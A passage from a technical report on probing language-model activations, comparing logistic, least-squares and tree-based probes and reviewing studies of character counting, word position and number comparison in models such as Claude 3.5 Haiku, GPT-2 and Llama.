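Suppose class 0 has one example at x = −1 and class 1 has one at x = 1. With a score of wx, the loss for each is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimizes it. The same problem arises whenever some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side, which statisticians call complete separation. Scaling up the weights then makes every correct prediction more confident.

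Probes are often trained on linearly separable data. Continuous data with at least as many dimensions as examples are practically always separable, whatever the labels, as with 500 examples of 768-dimensional activations. Data with far more examples can also be separable if the model represents the classes distinctly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when the classes are linearly separable, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The limit is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) finds the same boundary directly. This happens because, as the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, and soon only the examples nearest the boundary have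 a noticeable effect.

Convergence to the limiting direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only about halves the distance. The limit also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that it changes under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

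Most software avoids infinite weights by adding a penalty, such as λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty also decides which direction the probe finds. Suppose class 1 has examples at (1, 0) and (2, 4), and class 0 has examples at (−1, 0) and (−2, −4). Minimising the average cross-entropy plus the penalty gives these weights for the score of class 1:

| λ | Weights | Angle from the first axis |
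|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.06, 0.08) | 51° |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.28) | 39° |
| 0.1 | (1.27, 0.36) | 16° |
| 0.01 | (2.85, 0.25) | 5° |

All four probes classify every training example correctly. With a very strong penalty, the probabilities all stay near one half, every example counts equally, and the direction is the difference between the class means, at 53°. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, at 0°. Training accuracy is the same for all four probes, so cross-validation matters for choosing between them. The choice matters even more to researchers who plan to add the direction to a model's activations, because two probes with the same accuracy could give quite different vectors.

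### The case for least squares

Least squares has no such trouble with infinite weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts the two: regression has finite solutions even when it fits every label exactly, while separable classification has only a limiting direction. With a ridge penalty, the solution is a single formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

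Each row of X is an activation, each row of Y is a one-hot label, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse does not depend on the labels, so an experimenter can compute it once per layer and reuse it for every target. Running hundreds of fits with shuffled codes therefore takes little compute.

For two classes, unpenalised least squares and linear discriminant analysis find the same direction. Let d be the difference between the class means and C the covariance within the classes. Discriminant analysis uses the direction C⁻¹d, and least squares uses T⁻¹d, where T is the covariance of all the activations. T equals C + a·ddᵀ for some positive number a, so multiplying T by C⁻¹d gives a multiple of d, which means the two directions are parallel. If the means differ by (1, 1) and the variances within classes are 1 and 4, with no correlation, both methods use the direction (1, 0.25), which gives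 less weight to the noisier dimension. With equal class sizes, they also put the boundary in the same place.

With three or more classes the two methods can disagree, because least squares may mask a class. Often the scores still contain enough information to identify the correct class, but picking the largest score gives the wrong one. In the earlier example with classes at −1, 0 and 1, a point at x = 0.2 gets scores of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43, so picking the largest wrongly assigns it to the right-hand class. Its scores are much closer to the middle class's average scores (0.33, 0.33 and 0.33) than to the right-hand class's (−0.17, 0.33 and 0.83), so choosing the class with the nearest average scores gives the correct answer.

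Least squares can even give the same answer as a maximum-margin classifier (SVM). *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) studies two classes, coded −1 and 1, with more dimensions than examples. Infinitely many least-squares solutions can then fit every label exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. This solution matches the SVM's if the SVM gives every training example a score of exactly −1 or 1. The four-point example above fails this condition. The maximum-margin weights (1, 0) give the example at (2, 4) a score of 2, whereas least squares lowers it to 1 with weights of (1, −0.25), which point 14° to the other side of the axis.

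In enough dimensions, such examples become rare. For Gaussian features with equal variance in all d directions, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the two solutions coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

d > 10n ln n + n − 1

where n is the number of examples. An activation of 4,096 numbers satisfies this for at most 89 examples. Real activations are also far from having equal variance, and the paper's more general condition cannot hold when one direction has 70% of the variance. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's simulations show the two solutions agreeing in cases that the theorem does not cover. Still, the theorem offers little reassurance about a probe trained on thousands of examples.

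The same paper shows that a least-squares solution can classify well while predicting values badly. If the labels are −1 and 1 and the probe always predicts −0.05 or 0.05 with the correct sign, accuracy is 100% but R² is about 0.10. A low R² is therefore no reason to reject a least-squares probe as a classifier.

In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) trained whole networks, rather than probes, with each loss on 28 language, speech and image tasks. Square loss did as well or better on 22. Many of the gaps were small. For example, a fine-tuned BERT scored 94.0% with square loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy on the sentiment of film reviews. They trained the square-loss networks with settings tuned for cross-entropy, apart from a higher learning rate and a rescaled loss for tasks with 42 or more classes.

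This result only partly applies to probes. A network trained with square loss can change its representations to make the classes easy to fit and avoid masking any of them, but a probe has to work with frozen activations.

Later theoretical results on square loss are mixed. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) offers some theoretical support for it when the classes are clearly distinct. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that square loss applied after softmax learns more slowly than cross-entropy, by a factor of K/(K − 1) · p(1 − p), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability of the correct class. At the start p is 1/K and the factor is also 1/K, so with 1,000 classes learning begins 1,000 times more slowly. This slowdown does not affect a least-squares probe, which has no softmax and needs no gradient steps.

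### Why masking fades in many dimensions

One-hot least squares tries to fit, for each class, a linear function that is 1 on that class and 0 on all the others. If three class means lie on a line, no such function exists for the middle class. If they form a triangle, one exists for every class, because a plane can pass through any three heights above the corners. In general, for every one of K classes to have such a function, the class means must span K − 1 dimensions around their overall average.

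With fewer dimensions the fit is only partial. For K equally common classes with no variation inside them, let r be the number of dimensions that the means span. The score of the correct class, averaged over all classes, is

(r + 1) / K

For ten positions this gives 0.2 on a line, 0.3 on a circle and 1 for ten independent directions. A class cannot be masked if its own score at its mean exceeds 1/2 + 1/K. If P is the amount by which that score exceeds 1/K, the squares of the other classes' differences from 1/K at the same point sum to P(1 − P). When P is above 1/2, this sum is less than P², so no other class can score as high. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the classes on the circle fail it and none of them is masked.

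A few classes in a space of hundreds of dimensions will usually meet the condition comfortably. For the seven word positions in Nanda's experiment, the correct position would almost certainly get an average score of 1, ignoring noise. With 150 character counts in about six dimensions, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correct count would get an average score of only about 0.05, so one-hot least squares would be risky.

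### When no linear probe can succeed

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if all the class means are equal. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of its values at each. The result covers both kinds of probe, because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

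One half of the proof replaces every activation with the mean of its class. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, this cannot raise the average loss. If the class means are all equal, the replacements are identical, so no predictor can do better on them than a constant one.

The other half uses the gradient. The best constant logistic probe gives each class k a probability equal to its share of the examples, π_k. Averaging (π_k − y_k) h over the data gives

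π_k (μ − μ_k)

where μ_k is the mean of class k and μ is the overall mean. If any class mean differs from μ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step lowers the loss. The best constant prediction for one-hot least squares is also π_k, so half the squared error has exactly the same gradient there. The two probes start from the same point in the same direction and part ways only later.

One-hot least squares and logistic probes therefore agree on whether there is any linear information but can disagree widely about how much. For ten positions on a line, one-hot least squares gets 20% accuracy and a logistic probe gets 100%, both above the 10% from guessing. Regression on integer codes can miss linear information entirely. If nouns, verbs and adjectives are equally common, with codes 1, 2 and 3 and activations at 0, 1 and 0, the best line is flat and R² is 0, even though verbs have a different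 activation from the other two classes.

The theorem concerns losses, so it does not cover accuracy or AUC. Suppose class 0 has one example at −3 and three at 1, while class 1 has one at 3 and three at −1. Both means are 0, so both probes give constant predictions, but the rule "class 0 if x is above 0" is correct for six of the eight examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUC and adds that equal means in one sample do not guarantee equal means in new data. Nonlinear probes may also succeed where every linear probe fails.

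Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. Let z be the class, 0 or 1, and let w be another property, also 0 or 1. Suppose w equals z in three quarters of the examples of each class, and the activation is z − 2w. Both class means are then −0.5, so a linear probe for z finds nothing. But among examples with w = 0, the activation is exactly z. He et al. found this pattern in real image embeddings, the vectors that image models compute. After they equalised the overall means for patients with and without a chest tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis. A null result from a probe is more convincing if it also holds within such subgroups.

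### Least squares across 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* fits least-squares probes to 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, across six languages. For each word in a sentence, the researchers took the activation at the word's last token in every layer. They then used ridge regression to predict one-hot labels for the word's inflection and for its lexeme, which is the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share.

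The penalty was λ = 0.01, which is very light. In a direction where the activations have a variance of 1, 10,000 examples contribute 10,000 to XᵀX, so adding 0.01 shrinks the weight by about one part in a million. The penalty would matter mainly in directions with almost no variance. These are some of the English accuracies, by depth in the network:

| Model and target | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
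| GPT-2 Small, inflection | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.909 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inflection | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 Small, lexeme | 0.840 | 0.671 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | 0.864 | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lexeme | 0.845 | 0.610 | 0.599 |

Across all the English models and the five reported depths, inflection accuracy ranged from 0.897 to 0.982. It was also above 0.9 at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and between 0.8 and 0.9 in Turkish. Masking was unlikely to be a serious problem because inflection has few categories and the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

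These scores do not show how much the layers contribute, because accuracy is already about 0.9 at the start of the network, where the activation mostly reflects the word and not its context. A probe can score well by learning that "walked" is past tense, especially if the same words appear in the training and test sets. Many of the errors were on comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms. A confusion matrix would show this pattern, but overall accuracy does not.

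The lexeme results are harder to interpret because there are far more lexemes than inflections. If the lexemes outnumber the activation's dimensions, least squares cannot fit all their columns even without noise, so part of the decline in deeper layers might come from the probe. A small neural network trained with cross-entropy scored only slightly higher at most depths, which suggests that masking is not the main cause, although that network passed everything through only 64 hidden units. Fitting a logistic probe to the same activations would be a more direct test.

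## Reading position and number from real language models

In their October 2025 study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a least-squares probe and a logistic probe to the same quantity at the same layer, so the two can be compared on a real model as well as on synthetic data.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line in such a text will end, a model must infer how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are and how long the next word will be, because its input contains none of these directly.

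Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, ..., 150. By the third line of a passage, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The character count at a token includes the token's own characters. After layer 1, the two probes predict this count about equally well. The least-squares probe has an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 characters, as calculated earlier. The 150-class logistic probe has a root mean squared error of 5.

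Gurnee and colleagues warn that the high R² does not show a number line, and the class means in fact lie on a twisting curve. To measure the curve's shape, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the class means from layer 2. Six directions hold 95% of the variance, whereas a number line would need only one and 150 unrelated vectors would need 149. The class means form a curve like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three.

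The team also had a dictionary of features for the model. These features are directions learned without labels so that only a few are active on any input. Ten of them respond to the character count, each over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the representation appears coarser towards the end of a long line.

### Side bands in the probe's scores

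The logistic probe's score for a count of 60, for instance, peaks when the true count is near 60, falls on either side, and rises again farther away. A chart of every score against every true count has a bright diagonal with faint bands on both sides, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Similarities between the class means show the same pattern, so it isn't caused by how the probe was trained.

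Ringing arises when many positions are represented in a few dimensions. Ideally, each position's vector would resemble those of neighbouring positions and be at right angles to all the others, but that takes nearly as many dimensions as there are positions. With fewer dimensions, the closest approximation to this pattern has ripples.

A small calculation shows the effect. Place 150 positions evenly around a circle and describe each by five numbers: a constant, the sine and cosine of its angle, and the sine and cosine of twice its angle. With suitable scaling, two positions separated by an angle d have a similarity of

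(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

This is 1 when the positions are the same and 0 when they are 30 positions apart. It falls to −0.25 at about 44 positions, then rises to 0.2 at 75 positions, on the opposite side of the circle. A probe for position 60 would respond weakly at position 135, though the two positions have no special relationship. Gurnee and colleagues got similar bands from a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

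The curve also lets the model detect when the count is close to the line width, which a number line would not allow. An attention head, one of the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, compares two vectors by their dot product. If the model represented the count i and the line width k as single numbers, their dot product would be i × k, which grows with both and does not peak where they are nearly equal. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks just before the line is full.

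Gurnee and colleagues found a head that does this. They compared the weight vectors of their character-count probes with those of similar probes for line width. The highest cosine similarity was about 0.25 in the residual stream but close to 1 after the head's transformation, which matched each count to a slightly larger width. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets. The model needs several heads because one head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. A least-squares probe has a single weight vector for all counts, so it could not have revealed this mechanism.

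### Deleting and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first deleted it. At one early layer, they set to zero the part of each activation that lay in the main directions of the class means, and compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the class-mean directions had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. The researchers acknowledge that other features could share these directions, but in that case the deletion would probably have hurt predictions of ordinary words too.

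The researchers also replaced the model's character count in a prompt with lines of up to 50 characters. The prompt ends with "also called", 42 characters into a line. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including the space, which would take the line to 52, so the model predicts a line break. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, the researchers replaced the activations with the average activation for a different count, as described earlier. They gave "also" a count six lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. The word should fit if the new count at "called" is 40 or less. The replacement changed the model's choice between the word and a line break, even when the researchers restricted it to the six main directions.

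This is stronger evidence than the deletion because it moves the prediction in a chosen direction instead of only making it worse. But the published sweep over counts uses a single prompt, while the deletion experiment covers many texts.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to mislead the model through its input. In listings of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers inserted them into the aluminum prompt, they drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most left the line break as the top prediction, and most of those that disrupted the prediction were related to code.

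### Probes for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain the behaviour with probes and substitutions alone, and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had not yet separated line width from character count. They also did not expect the model to represent line width only at line-break tokens, and they started with one-dimensional linear regression. They worked out which quantities to look for from features learned without labels.

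A probe for line width at ordinary words could therefore have failed even though the model had computed the width, because attention heads retrieve it from an earlier line break when it is needed. Switching from least squares to logistic regression would not have helped. Before concluding that a model lacks some information, an experimenter should try other tokens and other definitions of the target as well as other probes.

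### The same count in open models

T-Tech's research post *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026) repeats parts of the study, using models with public weights. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and, at each layer, fitted a linear probe for the character count. The table gives the best layer for each model. The typical errors are this report's own calculation and assume that counts are spread evenly along the line.

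| Model | Best layer | R² | Typical error, characters | Variance of class means in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |

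These scores are well below the 0.985 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, low enough that the models might be counting tokens instead of characters. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a token averages about 4.5 characters. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, an ideal probe that used only the number of tokens since the line break would reach an R² of about 0.94 on T-Tech's lines, higher than any of the open models' scores. The same estimate for Gurnee and colleagues' mixture of line widths is about 0.95, so their probe probably used the lengths of individual tokens.

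T-Tech used a single line width of about 150 characters, which causes another ambiguity. The number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well. The result therefore cannot show which of them a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width.

R² is also a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m, but it predicted only 36.1% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the larger model. The Gemma-3 models that T-Tech tested all scored at least 63.9%, even Gemma-3-4B, whose R² was only 0.491. That model's class means lie almost entirely in three directions. Its R² may be low because the path of the means folds back on itself or because individual activations scatter widely around that path.

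### Is the path a circle?

T-Tech projected the class means onto their two main directions and measured how the angle around the centre changed from one count to the next. In Llama3.1-8B, 99.2% of the steps turned the same way, by an average of 1.94°. A straight-line fit to the angles gave one full turn every 154.7 characters, compared with 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B, which turned the other way. GPT-2's path was much less regular, with 57.7% of steps in the same direction and a period of 177.1 characters. T-Tech notes that a period of about 155 is close to the line width.

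The comparison of these paths with a pure circle is an original calculation. In the earlier table of three layouts, regression on ten positions around a circle had an R² of 0.63; with 150 positions, the R² is 0.61. Five of the seven open models score higher. Noise around the class means would only lower the score, so the class means in those models cannot simply be evenly spaced around a closed circle.

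An incomplete circle could explain the higher scores. In Llama3.1-8B, 149 steps of 1.94° cover about 289°, and positions spaced evenly along an arc of that size allow an R² of up to 0.86. A helix, which also rises steadily in a third direction, would allow a higher R².

Even the turning is weak evidence for a circle, because PCA often produces something similar from any smoothly changing sequence. Let t run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end. When the similarity between positions simply fades with distance, the first coordinate tends to follow half a wave, cos πt, and the second a full wave, cos 2πt. Together they trace a U-shaped arc rather than a circle. Measured from the centre, the angle along this arc still changes by 270°, or 1.81° per step. T-Tech's straight-line fit would give the arc a period of about 170 characters and explain 99% of the variation in angle, compared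 with 98% for Llama3.1-8B.

The period of 155 may therefore reflect the length of the lines more than anything specific to the models. Lines of 300 characters could test this, because if the period were fixed at 155, the representation would go around the circle nearly twice.

T-Tech's results for individual features are easier to interpret. The team used public sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large learned set. They averaged each feature's activity at every position and picked the features whose averages varied most. One feature in Llama3.1-8B peaks near position 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near position 69. In each of the three models with autoencoders, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line.

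Linear regression on one feature at a time would miss any feature that rises and falls symmetrically around the middle of the line. The features resemble the ten that track the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But T-Tech did not change any activations, and it describes its probe results as correlational.

### Word index in GPT-2 Small

Nanda's earlier experiment on word index had a similar difficulty with closely related quantities. He ran it with Wes Gurnee, later the first author of the line-break study. Every prompt began with the same passage of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words, each equally likely to be one, two or three tokens long. They took activations after layer 3 at the last token of each word, trained a seven-way logistic probe on 10,000 of them and tested it on 17,920. The probe's predictions were clearer for early words than for later ones. Nanda did not record the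 overall accuracy.

That omission matters because token index alone predicts word index well in these prompts. For example, the tenth token after the prefix is most likely to end the fifth word. Given the distribution of word lengths, the best possible guess from token index alone is right 55% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess. A probe could also detect whether the token begins with a space, which here means that the word is a single token. At a given token index, a short last word leaves more tokens for earlier words, so there are probably more earlier words. Using both clues raises the best possible accuracy to 61%. These percentages were calculated for this report, but Nanda names both confounds himself and puts the failure to balance token index first.

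His best evidence is the lean towards the correct word at a fixed token index. This rules out token index as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out the clue from the space.

Nanda also suggests that the probe may be reading a by-product of some other computation. If attention heads spread their attention evenly over the tokens since the last full stop, the total signal for "begins with a space" could grow with the number of words. He doubts that this is the full explanation because the probe identifies words in the middle as well as the first and last. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a logistic probe can identify every class from one steadily growing signal, as the example of ten positions on a straight line showed.

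He also notes that he tried only one prefix and one layer. As a next step, he proposes balancing the data, for instance by comparing third and fourth words that end at the same token index.

Nanda guessed that a model counts words from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop or line break. Gurnee and colleagues later found a similar mechanism for counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several heads in its first layer attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head switches at a different distance from the line break, and the sum of their outputs forms the curve. This makes Nanda's guess more plausible, but Gurnee and colleagues studied characters instead of words, and in a different model.

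### How large a number is, and which is larger

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Because a number's size is a quantity, they predicted it by ridge regression from the activation at the number's last token. They predicted the answer to the question, which is one of two classes, with a logistic probe at the last token of the prompt.

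The regression predicts the base-2 logarithm of each number. Doubling a number always adds 1 to its logarithm, so a 10% error counts the same for 50 as for 5 million. On a mixture of both notations, the regression on the best layer of Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%.

These predictions still aren't accurate enough to compare similar numbers. Because the numbers in the dataset range from two to nine digits, even an R² of 0.998 allows a root mean squared error of 0.34 in the logarithm, or about 27% in the number. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the two predicted sizes, accuracy fell once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. Below a difference of about 15%, the comparison was no better than guessing.

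The logistic probe generally did better on close pairs, and much better for four of the seven models. Its overall accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 93.5% to 98.9%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the probes also read different tokens. By the end of the prompt, the model has processed both numbers and may already have compared them.

A third probe helps separate these explanations. Yuchi and colleagues used linear regression at the last token of the prompt to predict log₂(a/b), which is positive when the first number is larger. This always beat comparing two predicted sizes, so part of the improvement comes from reading at that token. It did about as well as the logistic probe for three models, but for the other four the logistic probe was still much more reliable on close pairs.

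Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models carry out the comparison requested in the prompt. The loss could also contribute, since squared error makes the regression fit the exact size of large ratios, which doesn't matter for deciding which number is larger. Fitting least squares to the two answers, coded as 0 and 1, would help distinguish these explanations.

The very high R² also depends on the format of the data. A regression trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. For numbers in real scientific papers, the best R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may occupy different subspaces, which one linear probe cannot cover.

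The models' written answers were far less accurate than the logistic probes. With one worked example in the prompt, the accuracy of the written answers ranged from 50% to 70%. Llama-2-7B answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, while a probe on its activations scored 98.4%. The model nearly always chose the second number, and the correct answer in the worked example was also the second number.

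The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the task. Adding the logistic probe's loss to the training objective raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 91.6% to 94.8%. Adding the regression's loss did not help, presumably because the regression was already so accurate on this data. The experiment suggests that the choice of target can matter in training too, but it does not show how the original models used the information the probes decoded.

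### Which token is at a given place

A probe can also be trained to predict which token is at a fixed position. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, small recurrent networks read six tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 20, and then have to copy or reverse the sequence. The networks process one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier for each position to predict its token from the final state. Classification is the natural choice because the 20 tokens in the vocabulary have no inherent order.

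All the networks performed both tasks perfectly on held-out sequences, but the probes were less accurate, as these accuracies for the reversing task show. Random guessing would score 5%. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks that, unlike the simple network, have gates to control what they keep in their state.

| Network | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
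| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | 58.7% | 85.8% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 65.9% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 87.1% | 98.9% | 100% |

The GRU must retain the first token, because it outputs that token correctly at the end of the reversed sequence. The linear probe's 58.7% accuracy on that token therefore reflects how the GRU stores it. Linear probes have the most trouble reading the tokens that the gated networks output last. When the networks copy a sequence instead of reversing it, they output the first token first, and the probes read it perfectly. In that task, the probe's accuracy on the LSTM falls to 85.1% at the fifth position.

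The same method worked better on full sentences, where position means a grammatical role instead of a place in a list. In sentences such as "the tutor will help the engineer", classifiers chose the subject and the object from 77 occupations. With sentence vectors from ModernBERT, a transformer that encodes text, they were right 99.3% of the time for the subject and 96.5% for the object.

Some of the errors on the gated networks may come from how the researchers trained the probes. They also computed linear probes by formula, from a fitted description of how the state combines tokens with positions. For the first position in the LSTM's reversing task, the computed probe scored 75.6%, almost ten points more than the trained one. The trained probe made only five passes over its data, so it may not have reached the best linear fit. The computed probe also uses both parts of the LSTM's state,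 which could have given it an advantage. For the GRU, the computed probe scored 57.3% at the same position, slightly worse than the trained one, so the errors there are more likely to come from the probe being linear.

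## Nonlinear probes: boosted trees and small neural networks

The GRU in the last experiment output its first token without error, but linear probes identified that token less than 60% of the time. A probe whose scores are not linear in the activation might do better. The usual choices are boosted decision trees and small neural networks, which miss different kinds of structure.

### How XGBoost builds a probe

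A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single numbers in the activation, such as whether the 212th number is above 0.4. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a value. Gradient boosting fits many small trees in turn, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) is a popular implementation.

With two classes, every example starts with the same score, usually 0 or the log-odds of the positive class. XGBoost then repeats four steps.

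1. Convert each score to a probability p with the function σ. Compute the example's gradient, p − y, and its curvature, p(1 − p), where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one.
2. Grow a tree by trying thresholds on each coordinate and keeping the split with the highest gain, then do the same within each half, down to a set depth.
3. Give each leaf the value −G/(H + λ), where G and H are the sums of the gradients and curvatures of its examples.
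4. Multiply the leaf values by a learning rate, such as 0.1, and add them to the scores.

The formula for the leaf value comes from a quadratic approximation. Adding w to the score of every example in a leaf changes the cross-entropy by about Gw + Hw²/2, and a penalty on large leaf values adds λw²/2. The sum is lowest at w = −G/(H + λ), where it equals −½G²/(H + λ). The gain of a split is the improvement from having two leaves instead of one:

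gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

L and R stand for the two sides, and γ is an optional charge for each split.

For example, a node might contain eight examples, four positive and four negative, each with a predicted probability of 0.5. Each positive has a gradient of −0.5, each negative has a gradient of 0.5, and every curvature is 0.25. If a split puts three positives and one negative on the left and the rest on the right, the gradient sum G is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and the curvature sum H is 1 on both sides. Before the split, G is 0. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½(1/2 + 1/2 − 0) = 0.5, and the leaf values are 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. A split that separated the classes perfectly would have a gain of 2.

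The approximation is accurate here. With the full leaf values, the total cross-entropy falls from 5.55 to 4.79 and the penalty adds 0.25, for a net improvement of 0.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores move only to 0.05 and −0.05, and the next round starts from slightly different gradients. If every later round chose the same split, the left-hand score would climb towards ln 3, or 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, the share of positives on that side.

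For more than two classes, XGBoost computes the probabilities with softmax and grows one tree per class in every round. A probe for the 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku would therefore need 37,500 trees for 250 rounds. The trees avoid masking because two splits, at 6.5 and 7.5, are enough to isolate position 7 on a line.

XGBoost can also do regression, but integer coding then causes some of the same trouble as before. Trees can fit any numbering of well-separated classes, so the order of the codes no longer matters much. However, the trees still predict a verb for the ambiguous "cold", because that error comes from squared loss, which a more flexible probe doesn't change.

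### One coordinate at a time

Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by 1,000 doesn't change how a tree can split the data, so the activations don't need standardising. The huge values in some models' middle layers can distort the penalty in a logistic probe, but they aren't a problem for trees.

Rotating the activations can completely change the tree fitted to them. A logistic probe takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so it can use a direction that combines thousands of them as easily as a direction along one. A tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it has to approximate the combined direction with a series of steps.

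Suppose an activation has d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an example is positive if they sum to more than 0. A linear probe can be right every time. A single split at 0 on one coordinate is right with probability

½ + arcsin(1/√d) / π

This accuracy is 75% for two coordinates, 53% for 100 and 51.1% for 768. With 1,000 training examples, the measured accuracy of a split with no predictive value varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, which is more than the 1.1-point advantage of any one of the 768 coordinates. Adding together one well-chosen split on each of the 768 coordinates would still reach only about 79%. Getting close to 100% would take many thresholds per coordinate.

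This is an unfavourable case, since some coordinates of real activations often carry much more of the signal than others. Still, there is no obvious reason why training a language model would put a concept on a single coordinate of the residual stream.

The features that sparse autoencoders learn are better inputs for trees. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.999, and a tree could use it with one split. Some hidden units in a model's feed-forward steps also respond to a single recognisable concept, so they are reasonable inputs for trees too.

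However, the feature is inactive on the French phrase, so its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. Probes on autoencoder features outperformed the ordinary probes on only about 2% of datasets. All of those probes were logistic, so the study doesn't show how well XGBoost would do with the same features.

### Two patterns that defeat a linear probe

In the exclusive-or pattern, two coordinates are each 0 or 1, and an example is positive if exactly one of them is 1. If each of the four combinations has the same number of examples, both class means are (0.5, 0.5), so by the LEACE theorem no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction.

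A tree of depth two can represent the pattern exactly by splitting on one coordinate and then the other. But XGBoost chooses splits one at a time, and a first split on either coordinate leaves equal numbers of positives and negatives on each side. G is then 0 on both sides, so the gain is 0 and XGBoost makes no split.

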